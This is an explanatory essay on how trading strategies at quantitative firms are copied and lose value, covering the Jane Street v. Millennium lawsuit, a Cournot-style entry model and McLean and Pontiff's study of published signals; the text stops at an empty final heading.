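# Quantitative trading firms as a case of fast strategy copying and selection

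## Quantitative trading firms and the question of selection

A quantitative trading firm, or quant, uses rules run on computers to choose and carry out most of its trades. People write the rules, test them on past prices and decide how much money to put behind each. The computers then calculate what to buy and sell, and send the orders. Some quants are hedge funds, which are private funds that invest for institutions and rich individuals and can borrow money and bet on falling prices. Others trade their owners' money or are trading desks inside banks. A strategy is a rule for turning data into positions, together with the way the firm sizes and trades those positions.

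A quantitative trading firm that learns a rival's strategy can start using it without building a factory, and firms see their profits and losses every day. Good methods should therefore spread and bad ones disappear quickly, which makes the industry a natural place to study how far firms evolve in the biological sense.

### A simple strategy

Each day, buy the stocks that did worse than average yesterday and sell the ones that did better, in equal amounts. Lehmann and, separately, Lo and MacKinlay proposed this rule in 1990. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, later used it as a stand-in for the strategies of real funds, which keep their own rules secret. The position in stock *i* is

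$$w_i = -\frac{1}{N}(R_i - R_m)$$

where $R_i$ is yesterday's return on the stock and $R_m$ is the average return over all $N$ stocks. The minus sign makes this a bet on reversal: the further a stock rose above the average, the more of it the firm sells.

Suppose there are only four stocks, and yesterday they moved by +3, +1, −1 and −3 percent. If the firm follows the rule with $100 on each side, it buys $75 of the worst stock and $25 of the next worst. These are its long positions, which gain when prices rise. It also borrows $75 worth of the best stock and $25 worth of the second best, sells them, and must buy them back later. These are its short positions, which gain when prices fall. If the worst stock then rises by 1 percent and the best one falls by 1 percent, the firm makes $1.50. If all four stocks rise by 2 percent, it makes $2 on its long positions and loses $2 on its short positions.

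A portfolio is market-neutral when moves of the whole market cancel out like this. Holding equal dollar amounts long and short doesn't guarantee it, because the long stocks could swing more with the market than the short ones, but most funds that balance the dollars also balance the swings.

The rule might make money for two reasons. Investors may overreact, in which case prices then reverse. The firm also earns something, much as a dealer does, for buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. It loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, for instance because a large holder is selling out over several days.

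The signal is the part of a strategy that predicts returns, and it can be very short. *Feature Selection via the Intervened Interpolative Decomposition* (2022) gives a one-line signal similar to the rule above, which is the change in a stock's closing price over five days, divided by the price five days ago, with a minus sign in front.

The word "alpha" has several meanings. In academic use, as in *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (Lo, 2012), it is the average return beyond what a standard model of market risk predicts. Traders use the word more loosely. *101 Formulaic Alphas* (Kakushadze, 2016) applies it to more or less any expected return one may want to trade on, and also to the formula that produces that return. It is clearer to call the formula a signal and to keep "alpha" for the return beyond what exposure to the market and other known risks would earn.

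On paper, the one-day rule performed extraordinarily well. Khandani and Lo tested it on thousands of U.S. stocks and found an average return of 1.38 percent a day in 1995, or 345 percent over a year of 250 trading days. Its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above the risk-free rate divided by the yearly standard deviation, was 53.87 with the risk-free rate set to zero. Lo's figures for large U.S. company stocks from 1926 to 2010 give a ratio of about 0.4.

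Nobody could have earned this profit, because the rule required trading an average of 4,781 stocks a day, which was not feasible in 1995, and the simulation left out trading costs. Khandani and Lo guess, without measuring it, that the true Sharpe ratios were lower but probably not ten times lower. The returns were also highest among small companies, whose shares cost more to trade and change price after even a modest order. The rule returned 3.57 percent a day among the smallest tenth of companies and only 0.04 percent among the largest tenth.

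That movement is price impact, and it grows with the size of the order. According to *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008), putting more capital into a strategy increases impact and lowers returns, which limits how much capital the strategy can support. This limit is its capacity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a signal earns 0.10 percent per trade before costs, and impact reduces this by 0.01 percentage points for every $10 million the firm puts in. At $50 million the firm keeps 0.05 percent, or $25,000 a trade, which is the most it can make. At $100 million it makes nothing. The result is the same whether the $100 million belongs to one firm or to ten firms trading the same signal.

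Leverage is total positions, long plus short, divided by the firm's own capital. Khandani and Lo describe a portfolio with $100 million long and $100 million short that makes $2 million in a day. A firm holding it with $100 million of capital has leverage of 2 to 1 and earns 2 percent. A broker-dealer that can support the same portfolio with $25 million has leverage of 8 to 1 and earns 8 percent. If the portfolio had lost $2 million, the broker-dealer would have lost 8 percent of its capital instead of 2 percent.

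### Kinds of firm

Quants differ mainly in how long they hold a position, and the holding period largely settles what else they need.

Factor funds trade more slowly than other quantitative firms. A factor is a trait that many stocks share, such as cheapness or recent gains. A factor fund buys stocks that have the trait and shorts stocks that lack it, typically holding its positions for weeks or months. It needs company accounts, earnings forecasts and economic data as well as prices, and investors patient enough to sit through bad years. Because it trades infrequently, it can invest a lot of money.

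Statistical arbitrage covers strategies like the one-day rule. Khandani and Lo describe these as short-term bets on reversal across hundreds or thousands of stocks, with holding periods from seconds to days. A firm using them needs automated trading, substantial computing power, and software that decides which of several thousand small positions are worth the cost of changing.

High-frequency firms hold positions for seconds or much less and usually aim to end the day with none. They need speed above everything, so they pay to put their machines next to an exchange's and to have the fastest links between exchanges. Their strategies tend to work only with small amounts of capital, and many of these firms have no outside investors.

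A multi-manager fund is a way of organizing trading and has no single holding period. It divides its capital among many teams ("pods"), which may run any of the strategies above or pick stocks by judgement. If a team loses money, the fund cuts its capital or dismisses it. The fund needs a steady supply of teams to hire, lenders willing to finance high leverage, and a central office that monitors the pods' combined risk.

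The types of fund overlap. By 2007, according to Khandani and Lo, some statistical arbitrage funds had added slower strategies to gain capacity, while slower funds were adding faster ones as their trading systems improved. Even traditional stock-pickers were using enough software to count as quantitative investors in a loose sense.

### Do firms evolve?

Biologists and philosophers have summarized natural selection as a short list of conditions, and Richard Lewontin's version is the best known. Members of a population must differ from one another, offspring must resemble their parents, and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds variation, heredity and differences in fitness at the core of all such lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds that the process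 must repeat before it can explain adaptations.

None of the conditions involves genes, so we can test whether a market meets them. In *Market force, ecology and evolution*, Farmer (1998) compares a trading strategy to a species, its written form to the genotype, its buying and selling to the phenotype, and the capital behind it to the population. In this scheme, a strategy can spread without any firm having offspring, because its owner can put more money into it or another firm can adopt it. Farmer also points out that strategies face no barrier to interbreeding, so a firm can combine a signal from one source with a trading method from another.

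It is harder to say whether firms themselves evolve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that they barely do. He was answering the claim that selection must occur wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their traits, and he asked how much selection occurs. By the Price equation, a formula for how fast a trait spreads, competition does little to spread a trait unless the trait is also inherited.

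He argued that corporations pass on their traits poorly. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and a chief executive cannot be copied into a division that the company spins off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, the effects of any earlier selection have been lost. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million letters.

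Corporations have also had too few generations. Yudkowsky estimates that a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and that corporations have had ten at most.

His third point is that people design firms. Whether a firm survives or goes bankrupt carries at most one bit of information, so ten rounds that each eliminate half the firms can do no more than pick the best of about a thousand starting designs. A founder can think up a plan that would take hundreds of bits to specify, and bankruptcy then adds only a few more.

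Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent companies go bust and that the survivors are therefore better than average. He compares the survivors to stars. Long-lived stars are overrepresented among those we see tonight, but they do not pass their longevity on to new stars.

The second half of the essay considers the opposite case, tiny machines that build exact copies of themselves. Despite perfect inheritance, these machines would not evolve if their designers encrypted the building instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambled the whole. Every working machine would then be identical, leaving no variation for selection to act on. Even if some flaw did pass from parent to copy and happened to help, it might cut the copying time only from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, a negligible advantage. The machines would also run out of material after a few generations, and few would die afterwards to make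 room for new ones. Selection can therefore fail either because copying is too poor to build on or because it is so good that no variation remains. In this respect at least, an organization staffed by identical copies of one AI model would be closer to the machines than to a corporation.

The argument concerns whether selection can build complex adaptations, which is a narrower question than the essay's title suggests. One reader commented that a single step of selection can matter a great deal without building anything, as when one machine in a large population loses its off switch. Another raised an objection more relevant to trading, that a company's successful idea can spread to other companies without any reproduction. A third replied that this happens far less than one would think, citing how few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control decades after its advocates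 began promoting it to them. The second reader then weakened the claim from "likely" to something closer to "conceivable". They disagreed about how easily one firm can copy another, which a comment thread could not settle.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reaches a similar view of firms by a different argument. Gwern grants that companies vary and that markets select among them, but says that replication is missing. If the best-run company could clone itself, its descendants would by now have taken over every industry. Instead, large gaps in efficiency between companies persist for years.

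Gwern still sees a role for bankruptcy, because the threat of it limits how far a company's planning can drift from what is profitable. Managers plan with quick, detailed measures such as the number of daily users. These let people learn fast, but they can be the wrong measures. Bankruptcy is slow and crude. It gives one bit of feedback on perhaps billions of decisions, with no indication of which decision was bad, but good internal numbers cannot put it off forever. On this view, selection can matter a lot even if all the design comes from planning.

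The economist Robin Hanson (2025) argues that selection is the main reason corporate cultures improve at all. He says that bad firms die and new firms copy the better cultures, while deliberate attempts to change a culture take about five years and fail about two times in three. There is also some evidence against Gwern's picture of companies that cannot even stay like themselves. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, finds that firms with strong cultures tend to still have them a decade later, and that most of the variation in culture dates from around the firm's founding. This gives selection something stable to act on, but it does not show that a new firm can copy an old one's culture, which Hanson's argument requires and Yudkowsky doubts.

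### Why trading firms are a useful test

Quantitative trading firms come closer to meeting the conditions for selection than most companies do, partly because their rules are written down. Kakushadze published 101 signals belonging to WorldQuant, a quantitative investment firm, as formulas that are also computer code, and 80 of them were in live use when he wrote. A car maker could not publish its methods as completely. If heredity fails in ordinary companies because their methods are only in people's heads, it should fail less in trading firms.

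New firms can also enter the market fairly quickly. A new fund needs capital, data and a broker, and it can rent much of the rest, though a high-frequency firm has more to build. In Khandani and Lo's database of hedge funds, the number of market-neutral stock funds grew rapidly in the two years before mid-2007, to just over 100.

Results come daily, often for each strategy separately, so a manager has far more information than Gwern's single bit. But the results are noisy. After *T* years, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of *S* has earned on average *S* times the square root of *T* standard deviations. To average two standard deviations above zero, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 4 needs three months, and one with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years. Lo calls hedge funds the "Galapagos islands" of finance because evolution there is visible to the naked eye. However, *How Market Ecology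 Explains Market Malfunction* (2020) models a market with three strategies whose owners reinvest their profits, and finds that the market moves toward efficiency very slowly.

All of this assumes that copying a strategy costs almost nothing, which needs testing. The one-day rule gives some reason to doubt it, because anyone could read the rule in 1990, but trading it across the whole market was still not feasible five years later. A rival who gets hold of a signal still needs the trading system, the data and the cheap borrowing. Kakushadze chose his 101 formulas partly for their simplicity and mentions countless others too complex to present. A firm of this kind also combines its signals, up to hundreds of thousands or more, into a single portfolio. When one signal calls for buying 1,000 shares and another for selling 800, the firm sends an order for 200 and saves the cost of trading the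 rest. Someone who copied only the first signal would pay to trade all 1,000.

If the premise does hold, the second half of Yudkowsky's argument applies. Firms that copy one another well will differ little and own the same stocks. In August 2007, a number of quant funds that apparently held much the same positions lost heavily within the same three days.

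## How trading strategies are copied and what copying costs

A firm that wants to use a rival's strategy must learn it and then build an operation that can trade it. Either step can take little time or money while the other takes a lot. The one-day reversal rule was free to learn but expensive to trade. A secret pattern in a few heavily traded stocks might take years to find, but a well-equipped trader could start using it the day after someone explained it.

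A firm that already owns a strategy can start the same program on a second machine in minutes. But two copies trading the same stocks share one limit on how much they can trade profitably, so the second adds little once the first is near that limit. The firm gains more by taking the strategy to a new market, but it must then pay for data, exchange connections and testing again.

### Which parts copy cheaply

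| Part of the strategy | What a copier has to learn | What a copier then has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A formula, often short | Almost nothing |
| Data cleaning | Many small corrections that few firms write up | Data licences and people to check the data |
| Portfolio construction | Risk limits and settings | Commercial software |
| Execution | How its own orders move prices | Trading systems, and losses while it learns |
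| Speed | Little that is secret | Machines beside the exchange and fast links |
| Credit lines | Little that is secret | Enough capital and history to satisfy lenders |

A mistake in data cleaning can ruin a copied strategy even when the signal is copied perfectly. For example, four stocks' prices might have moved by +3, +1, −1 and −50 percent yesterday, the last because the company split its shares two for one. Each of its shares is worth half as much, but every holder has twice as many. If the copier's data don't correct for the split, the reversal rule puts the whole long side of the portfolio into that stock, because it is the only one below the average of −11.75 percent. The original firm, with corrected data, would treat the stock as unchanged.

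Execution matters just as much as the signal. Suppose two firms trade a signal that earns 0.10 percent per trade before costs. One firm pays 0.04 percent to trade and keeps 0.06 percent, while the other pays 0.09 percent and keeps 0.01 percent, so the first makes six times as much from the same signal. Firms learn to trade cheaply largely by studying what happened to their own past orders, and a newcomer has none to study. Replication fidelity, which is how closely a copy matches its original in the traits that matter for success, is low in this example even though the signal was copied exactly.

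A firm can buy speed, but speed is only useful if the firm is faster than its competitors, so a copier that matches the original's speed may still arrive second. Lenders set borrowing terms, so a hedge fund that learns everything about a broker-dealer's portfolio still cannot borrow on the same terms.

### How strategies pass between firms

Published research is the cheapest source of strategies to copy. A paper gives the formula, the data behind it and the average return, and sometimes the code. It usually leaves out most of the details of how to carry out the trades. It may not account for trading costs, and it seldom describes the variations that failed, which a copier may then waste time repeating. Other firms can read the paper too, and returns tend to fall after publication.

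Other methods spread through products that many firms buy. The stock-pickers whom Khandani and Lo counted as quants got their methods from screening software, portfolio-construction tools and automated trading platforms. A vendor may sell the same risk model to hundreds of clients. Two clients with different signals will then cut many of the same positions, because the model rates those positions as risky. Their portfolios become more alike without either firm learning the other's signal, and the firms may not realize this is happening.

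An investor can also buy a strategy's returns without learning how to run it. Exchange-traded funds that hold cheap stocks, or stocks with recent gains, charge a small fraction of 1 percent a year and follow rules that the index provider publishes. Most do not use the short positions, leverage and frequent trading of a hedge fund. Some products restore part of this, such as "130/30" funds, which buy $130 million of stocks and short $30 million of others for every $100 million of capital. In 2007, Khandani and Lo described these funds as among the fastest-growing parts of institutional money management.

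Working out a rival's strategy from prices and orders is much harder. Most exchanges publish trades without the traders' names. If a firm nets its signals against one another, it sends only the difference to the market, and many combinations of signals could have produced the same order. An observer may still notice that somebody is buying steadily and trade ahead of them, which can cost the buyer money even if nobody learns why they were buying.

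Two firms can also arrive at the same strategy without copying each other, as two sets of researchers did when they separately proposed the one-day rule. Firms that search the same price history should expect this to happen often. Suppose two firms test the same 10,000 formulas on the same 20 years of prices, and none of the formulas predicts anything. Both firms keep the formulas that pass a test that a useless formula has a 1 percent chance of passing. Each firm will keep about 100 formulas, and both will keep the same ones because they ran the same test on the same data.

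Firms can arrive at the same strategy, or even the same mistake, independently, so these similarities are weak evidence of copying. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence. A copied strategy may inherit an odd cut-off or a pointless rounding rule, which a firm searching separately is unlikely to reproduce. This difference matters to whether firms evolve, because independent discovery makes firms similar without inheritance, much as bats and birds evolved wings separately.

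Staff who change firms can bring knowledge that papers and products leave out. A researcher who takes no code or files still remembers which ideas worked, roughly how much they earned, and which ones failed after a year of work. The colleagues, cleaned data and trading systems stay behind, but that may not be much of an obstacle if the new employer already has good systems.

### Jane Street v. Millennium

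In April 2024 Jane Street, a New York firm that trades with its own capital, sued Millennium Management, a multi-manager fund with more than $60 billion. Two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, had resigned from Jane Street that February and joined Millennium. Jane Street accused them of taking a trade secret, which is information that has value because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect.

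According to Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024), the firm began researching the opportunity in 2018, and the team grew from five people to about 25. In 2023 it made a series of trades mainly to test whether a surprising pattern was real, accepting that some would be expensive. Profits then multiplied in the second half of the year. Jane Street blacked out nearly all the details, but at a hearing on April 19 the defendants' lawyers let slip that the strategy involved options in India. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), the hearing also revealed that the strategy had made $1 billion.

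Jane Street listed three kinds of secret. The first was signals and tested methods for trading on them, including the knowledge that the methods were profitable. The second was what it had learned about the market by risking money in the 2023 tests. The third was a set of models that ran during the trading day, with their settings and training data. Jane Street alleged that the traders were using rules of thumb from the first two categories, but it did not allege that they were using the models. The defendants had confirmed that they were not using sophisticated automated programs to trade. Jane Street was therefore accusing them mostly of taking knowledge that a person could remember.

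Some of what Jane Street considered most valuable was knowing that an unlikely-sounding trade worked. The firm said its own staff didn't believe the finding at first. A rival who knows the answer can skip the years of research and the expensive tests. This complicates the idea that quants should copy well because they write their rules down.

The complaint's evidence of copying was circumstantial. Jane Street alleged that profits from the strategy fell by more than 50 percent in March 2024, the month after Schadewald left. It also alleged that its broker had paused its orders twice that month, which had never happened before with this strategy, and had told it about another firm's trading. Jane Street concluded that Millennium had begun trading the same strategy in mid-February. It also claimed that no outsider could have worked out the strategy from market data. If both claims are right,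 Jane Street could detect a rival from market results and its broker's information, but a rival could not have learned the strategy from those sources.

The defendants denied taking anything secret. Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024) reports that Schadewald said Jane Street seemed to be claiming any type of options trading in India as its own. He said the pair could not have cost Jane Street more than $150 million in February and March, because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. He suggested that Jane Street's losses came from the extreme risks it took.

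A new competitor can cost the incumbent more than it earns itself, because its trades worsen prices for both firms. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate capacity, a firm with $50 million makes $25,000 a trade. If a rival adds $25 million, the extra impact halves the first firm's profit to $12,500 and the rival makes $6,250, so the incumbent loses twice what the rival gains. In the Indian options case, the $150 million loss is almost 40 times the $4 million gain. That market may not behave like the example, but the gap makes it hard to blame the whole loss on the two traders, unless the $4 million, which is the defendants' own figure, is incomplete.

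Jane Street's later profits are also evidence against a lasting loss. In a motion reported by Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium* (2024), the defendants argued that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the traders left. The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026) reports that Jane Street India's trading gains grew nearly six-fold in the 2025 fiscal year. That figure includes other trading, and Jane Street might have earned even more without a competitor. Still, if copying had destroyed the strategy's value, these results should show some effect.

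The two sides also disagreed about how much there was to learn. The defendants said the strategies rested on "textbook" principles. Jane Street answered that, if so, other Millennium traders would already have been using them (Bloomberg, 2024). This is a reasonable point, because Millennium had held Indian regulatory approval since 2016 and so already had access to the market (Bloomberg, July 2024). If Jane Street was right, Millennium had already paid much of the cost of running the strategy and lacked only the knowledge, which it could get by hiring two people. The defendants' account implies instead that Millennium hired skilled traders who would have found the opportunity in any market they knew well.

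The court never decided between these accounts. Judge Paul Engelmayer refused to bar the traders from using the strategy while the case went on, and in May he doubted that Jane Street had identified a protectable secret. In July he ruled that the defendants had not adequately alleged unconscionable conduct, so he threw out their defense based on Jane Street's own "highly unusual" trading. That ruling did not settle what had caused the fall in profits. The parties settled that December on undisclosed terms, without a ruling on whether the law protects a trading strategy as a trade secret, a question Claims Journal (2024) noted the case had raised.

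The lawsuit put Jane Street's secret at risk in another way. The judge ordered the firm to describe the strategy in more detail and show the description to the two traders, despite its objection that this would give them a "roadmap". The accidental mention of India then drew the attention of the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). In its interim order, included in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), SEBI traces its inquiry to press reports of the case.

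In that order, dated July 3, 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank stocks. It alleged that the firm traded heavily in the stocks and their futures to move the index, so that its much larger positions in index options would gain. On January 17, 2024, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the 12 stocks, according to National Stock Exchange of India figures that measure the options in equivalent amounts of stock. Kansal (2025) counts 18 days of alleged manipulation between January 2023 and March 2025. SEBI barred Jane Street from the market and demanded ₹48.4 billion, or about $570 million, in what it called unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) gives the firm's total trading gains in India over that period as $4.3 billion.

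Jane Street denies the allegations and says the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying and selling related assets whose prices have drifted apart. Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* reports that SEBI lifted the ban on July 18, 2025, after the firm deposited the money. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that two earlier reviews, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, found no proof of manipulation. In October 2026 an appeals tribunal was still considering whether Jane Street could see more of SEBI's documents, and SEBI was still investigating the matter, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*.

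Because the complaint is redacted, it is unclear whether the trades that SEBI objects to were the strategy in the lawsuit. If they were, and if SEBI is right about them, part of the profit depended on having enough capital to move an index. A rival that knew the strategy but lacked that capital could not have copied that part. The dispute also shows that trading records may reveal little about a strategy. SEBI could see which trades were Jane Street's, which a competitor normally cannot, but it still disagreed with the firm about their purpose.

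### The earlier Renaissance case

Millennium had faced a similar claim two decades earlier. Renaissance Technologies, mathematician Jim Simons's quant firm, sued after two of its researchers, Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, went to work for Millennium. Renaissance accused them of misusing its trade secrets, which they denied. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of Renaissance, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, the parties settled, and Millennium agreed to pay $20 million and dismiss the two men.

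Again there was no verdict on what the researchers had taken. But the reported terms, under which Millennium parted with them, suggest Renaissance thought the secret was in their heads. If the worry had been stolen files, Millennium could have deleted the files and kept the researchers. Their departure would not, however, remove anything they had already taught their colleagues.

### Delaying the copy

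It is much easier for a court to find out whether someone works for a competitor than whether that person is using a particular idea. Many trading firms therefore rely on non-compete clauses, which forbid an employee to join a rival for a set period, often between six months and two years. Some pay the employee to stay at home during this period, an arrangement known as garden leave.

The delay is worth most when a strategy loses its value quickly. Suppose a strategy will earn $20 million this year and its profits will then halve each year, for a total of $40 million. A rival that hires someone who knows the strategy can compete for all $40 million if the person starts today, but for only $20 million after a year of leave and $10 million after two. If profits instead fell by 10 percent a year, they would total $200 million, and $180 million would remain after a year of leave. A high-frequency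 firm should therefore gain more from a year of leave than a slow factor fund does. The employee's knowledge also becomes outdated during the leave as the old firm changes its models.

Jane Street did not typically ask for non-competes and relied on confidentiality agreements instead. It said this was part of a collaborative culture, and that in 24 years it had never before sued a former employee. Schadewald's agreement covered information in his "mind or memory", but made an exception for general skills, knowledge and experience. Nearly the whole lawsuit was about which of these two categories the disputed knowledge belonged to. Jane Street also alleged that both traders started at Millennium almost immediately, although traders customarily take time off between firms. Requiring a year of paid leave would have cost Jane Street some salary, but it would have made much of the dispute unnecessary.

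American law on non-competes varies by state. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all of them, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025. California refuses to enforce non-competes against ordinary employees. New York's governor vetoed a ban in December 2023, and courts there may enforce a clause that is reasonable in length and scope and protects a legitimate interest such as a trade secret. They are more likely to do so if the employer pays the employee during the restriction. A 2025 Florida law lets employers hold many highly paid workers to restrictions of up to four years.

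### When copying is nearly free

Copying a trading strategy costs almost nothing when the signal is public or when a firm runs another copy of its own program. It can also be cheap for one established firm to copy another, since both already have the data, trading systems and credit. The main cost may then be hiring someone who knows the strategy, which Millennium could afford. A new fund that hired the same traders would have had to build or rent nearly everything else, so strategies probably spread more easily among established firms than from established firms to new ones.

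Because of secrecy, firms copy strategies internally less freely than the technology allows. Jane Street said that a Millennium pod does not share its strategies with the rest of the firm, and alleged that this lets Millennium profit from other firms' secrets while keeping them from spreading. But pods also have an ordinary reason to guard their work if their pay depends on it. On Jane Street's own team, according to the complaint, Spottiswood advised against sharing details internally or putting interns on related projects, and Schadewald suggested hiding the strategy's profits from the firm's internal records. Sharing the strategy would have let more colleagues reuse it within the firm, but it would also have increased the number who could leave with it.

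Even a copy made by the same people may differ from the original. Schadewald said that Millennium limited how much his team could lose in a day, while Jane Street had taken far larger risks. How a firm sizes its trades is part of its strategy. If he was right about the limits, then even if Jane Street was right about everything else, Millennium would have been trading the same signal with smaller bets and would have had to cut its positions at losses that Jane Street could tolerate.

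## Alpha decay: how a strategy's return falls as others adopt it

A firm that copies a strategy perfectly will usually earn less than the original firm did, because both now compete for the same price movement. Suppose a signal predicts that a stock will rise from $100 to $101 by the end of the day. The first firm buys until its orders have pushed the price to $100.40. A second firm with the same signal can then gain at most 60 cents a share, and its buying pushes the price to $100.80. A third firm could gain at most 20 cents a share, which may not cover its costs.

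The signal was right for all three firms, but each purchase moves the price closer to the level the signal predicts, which leaves less profit for whoever trades next.

Alpha decay is the fall in a strategy's alpha over time, whatever its cause. The return may fall because of competition, because it was partly luck to begin with, or because the market changed for reasons unrelated to copying.

### A model of entry

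In a hypothetical example, a strategy returns 10 percent a year after trading costs on the first dollar invested, and 1 percentage point less for every $1 billion that all firms together invest in it. Each firm invests the amount that makes it the most money, given what the others invest.

| Identical firms | Total invested | Return | Combined profit | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 billion | 5% | $250 million | $250 million |
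| 4 | $8 billion | 2% | $160 million | $40 million |
| 9 | $9 billion | 1% | $90 million | $10 million |

When a firm adds money, it earns the current return on the new money but lowers the return on what it has already invested. A lone firm stops at $5 billion because beyond that point it would lose more on the old money than it gained on the new. When nine firms use the strategy, each has only $1 billion in it. Most of the loss caused by a firm's extra investment falls on its rivals, so each firm keeps investing until the return is much lower.

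To get the general result, let *a* be the return on the first dollar, *b* the fall in the return for each $1 billion, *k* one firm's investment and *K* the total. The firm's profit is *k* times (*a* − *bK*), and it stops adding money when the return on new money equals the loss on the old:

$$a - bK = bk$$

With *N* identical firms, *K* equals *Nk*, and so

$$k=\frac{a}{b(N+1)}, \qquad K=\frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

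$$\text{return}=\frac{a}{N+1}, \qquad \text{combined profit}=\frac{N}{(N+1)^2}\cdot\frac{a^2}{b}$$

This is Cournot's nineteenth-century model of competing producers, with invested capital in place of output. If the four firms agreed to invest a total of $5 billion, they would make $62.5 million each instead of $40 million. But any one of them could then raise its own stake from $1.25 billion to $3.125 billion and make nearly $98 million, so the agreement would be hard to keep.

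How many firms enter depends on what it costs to copy the strategy. Say each firm must spend $10 million a year on data, staff and systems. Nine firms just cover this. A tenth would bring each firm's profit down to about $8.3 million, so it stays out and the return stays at 1 percent. If the cost were $2.5 million, 19 firms would enter and the return would fall to 0.5 percent. Writing *F* for the yearly cost per firm, entry stops when

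$$\text{return}=\sqrt{bF}$$

The starting return *a* does not appear in this formula. A signal that began at 20 percent would attract more firms and end up at the same 1 percent, so in this model the returns of the best signals fall furthest. The return would fall to zero only if copying were free.

A strategy's success depends on how common it is, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Even an exact copy of a very profitable strategy can be a bad investment if enough firms already run it.

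Real firms, unlike those in the model, have to estimate *b* and can't see how much their secretive rivals have invested. If they all guess too low, together they can put more than $10 billion into this strategy and lose money.

### Returns that were partly luck

A strategy's returns can fall even if no one has copied it. Researchers and trading firms test many signals and keep the ones with the best past returns, some of which were due to luck. Choosing a signal because it fits chance patterns in past data is called overfitting. Those patterns don't carry over into new data, so the returns fall.

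For example, suppose every signal in a large group has a true return of 0.40 percent a month, but luck spreads the measured returns around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points. If journals publish only the signals that measured above 0.50 percent, the published returns will average about 0.63 percent. In later data the same signals will average about 0.40 percent, a drop of more than a third even if nobody has traded on them.

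Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, show how strategies perform later when their past returns were due only to luck. Following a proposal by the economist Campbell Harvey, they formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, such as one that buys every stock whose symbol starts with A and shorts every stock whose symbol starts with B. Some had excellent past returns, but the best ones returned about zero on average in later years.

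Published signals have performed too well for all of them to have been statistical accidents. It is harder to tell how much of the decline in their returns came from luck inflating the original results and how much came from other investors trading on the same signals.

### What happened to 97 published signals

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) uses the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, usually several years, to separate two reasons a signal's returns might fall. Any part of the original return that was due to luck should disappear as soon as the data end. Investors who learn about the signal from the journal can't trade on it until publication, so any decline they cause should come after that.

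McLean and Pontiff (2016) rebuilt 97 signals from 80 peer-reviewed studies. Every signal used public data and had been statistically significant at the 5 percent level in its original study. For most signals, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. They tracked monthly returns up to 2013.

| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
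|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines in the last column differ slightly from what the averages imply because McLean and Pontiff estimated them by comparing each signal's returns with its own earlier returns. They treat the 26 percent decline as the most that luck could explain, since some traders read drafts before publication and their trading would also lower returns. That leaves at least 32 percentage points of the later decline attributable to investors who learned from the published paper.

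This division is uncertain. The estimated drop before publication is 0.150 percentage points a month with a standard error of 0.077, so the true drop could be close to zero or as much as half the original return. McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft, which covered 82 signals, estimated declines of about 10 percent before publication and 35 percent after it. Between the two versions, the share they attributed to luck more than doubled, while the share they attributed to publication changed less, from 25 to 32 percentage points.

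Trading also became cheaper over these decades, so returns might have fallen anyway. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared signals within the same month, which cancels out any change that affects all of them equally. The decline after publication was still 53 percent, but the decline before publication rose to 31 percent, leaving 22 percentage points attributable to publication.

The best evidence that investors were learning comes from their trades. Short interest is the fraction of a company's shares that investors have borrowed and sold. In the period covered by the original studies, it was 0.14 percentage points higher among the stocks that a signal ranked worst than among those it ranked best. After publication, this gap was more than three times as large. Trading volume in the stocks rose by about 19 percent, after allowing for the general growth in trading. If returns had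 fallen only because the original results were partly luck, short selling would not have increased. Some of the increase came before publication, which supports the view that traders were reading drafts.

After a signal was published, its returns also began to move with those of other published signals, to which they had previously had no relation. Before publication, its returns had tended to rise and fall with those of other unpublished signals, but this link almost vanished. McLean and Pontiff suggest that the same investors were now trading the published signals as a group.

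For every extra 0.10 percentage points of original monthly return, a signal in their data lost about 0.055 points more after publication. The entry model also predicts that the best signals fall furthest, but the extra loss was nearly as large, 0.053 points, in the period before publication. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because the signals with the highest measured returns are also the most likely to have been lucky.

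### Signals that nobody had published

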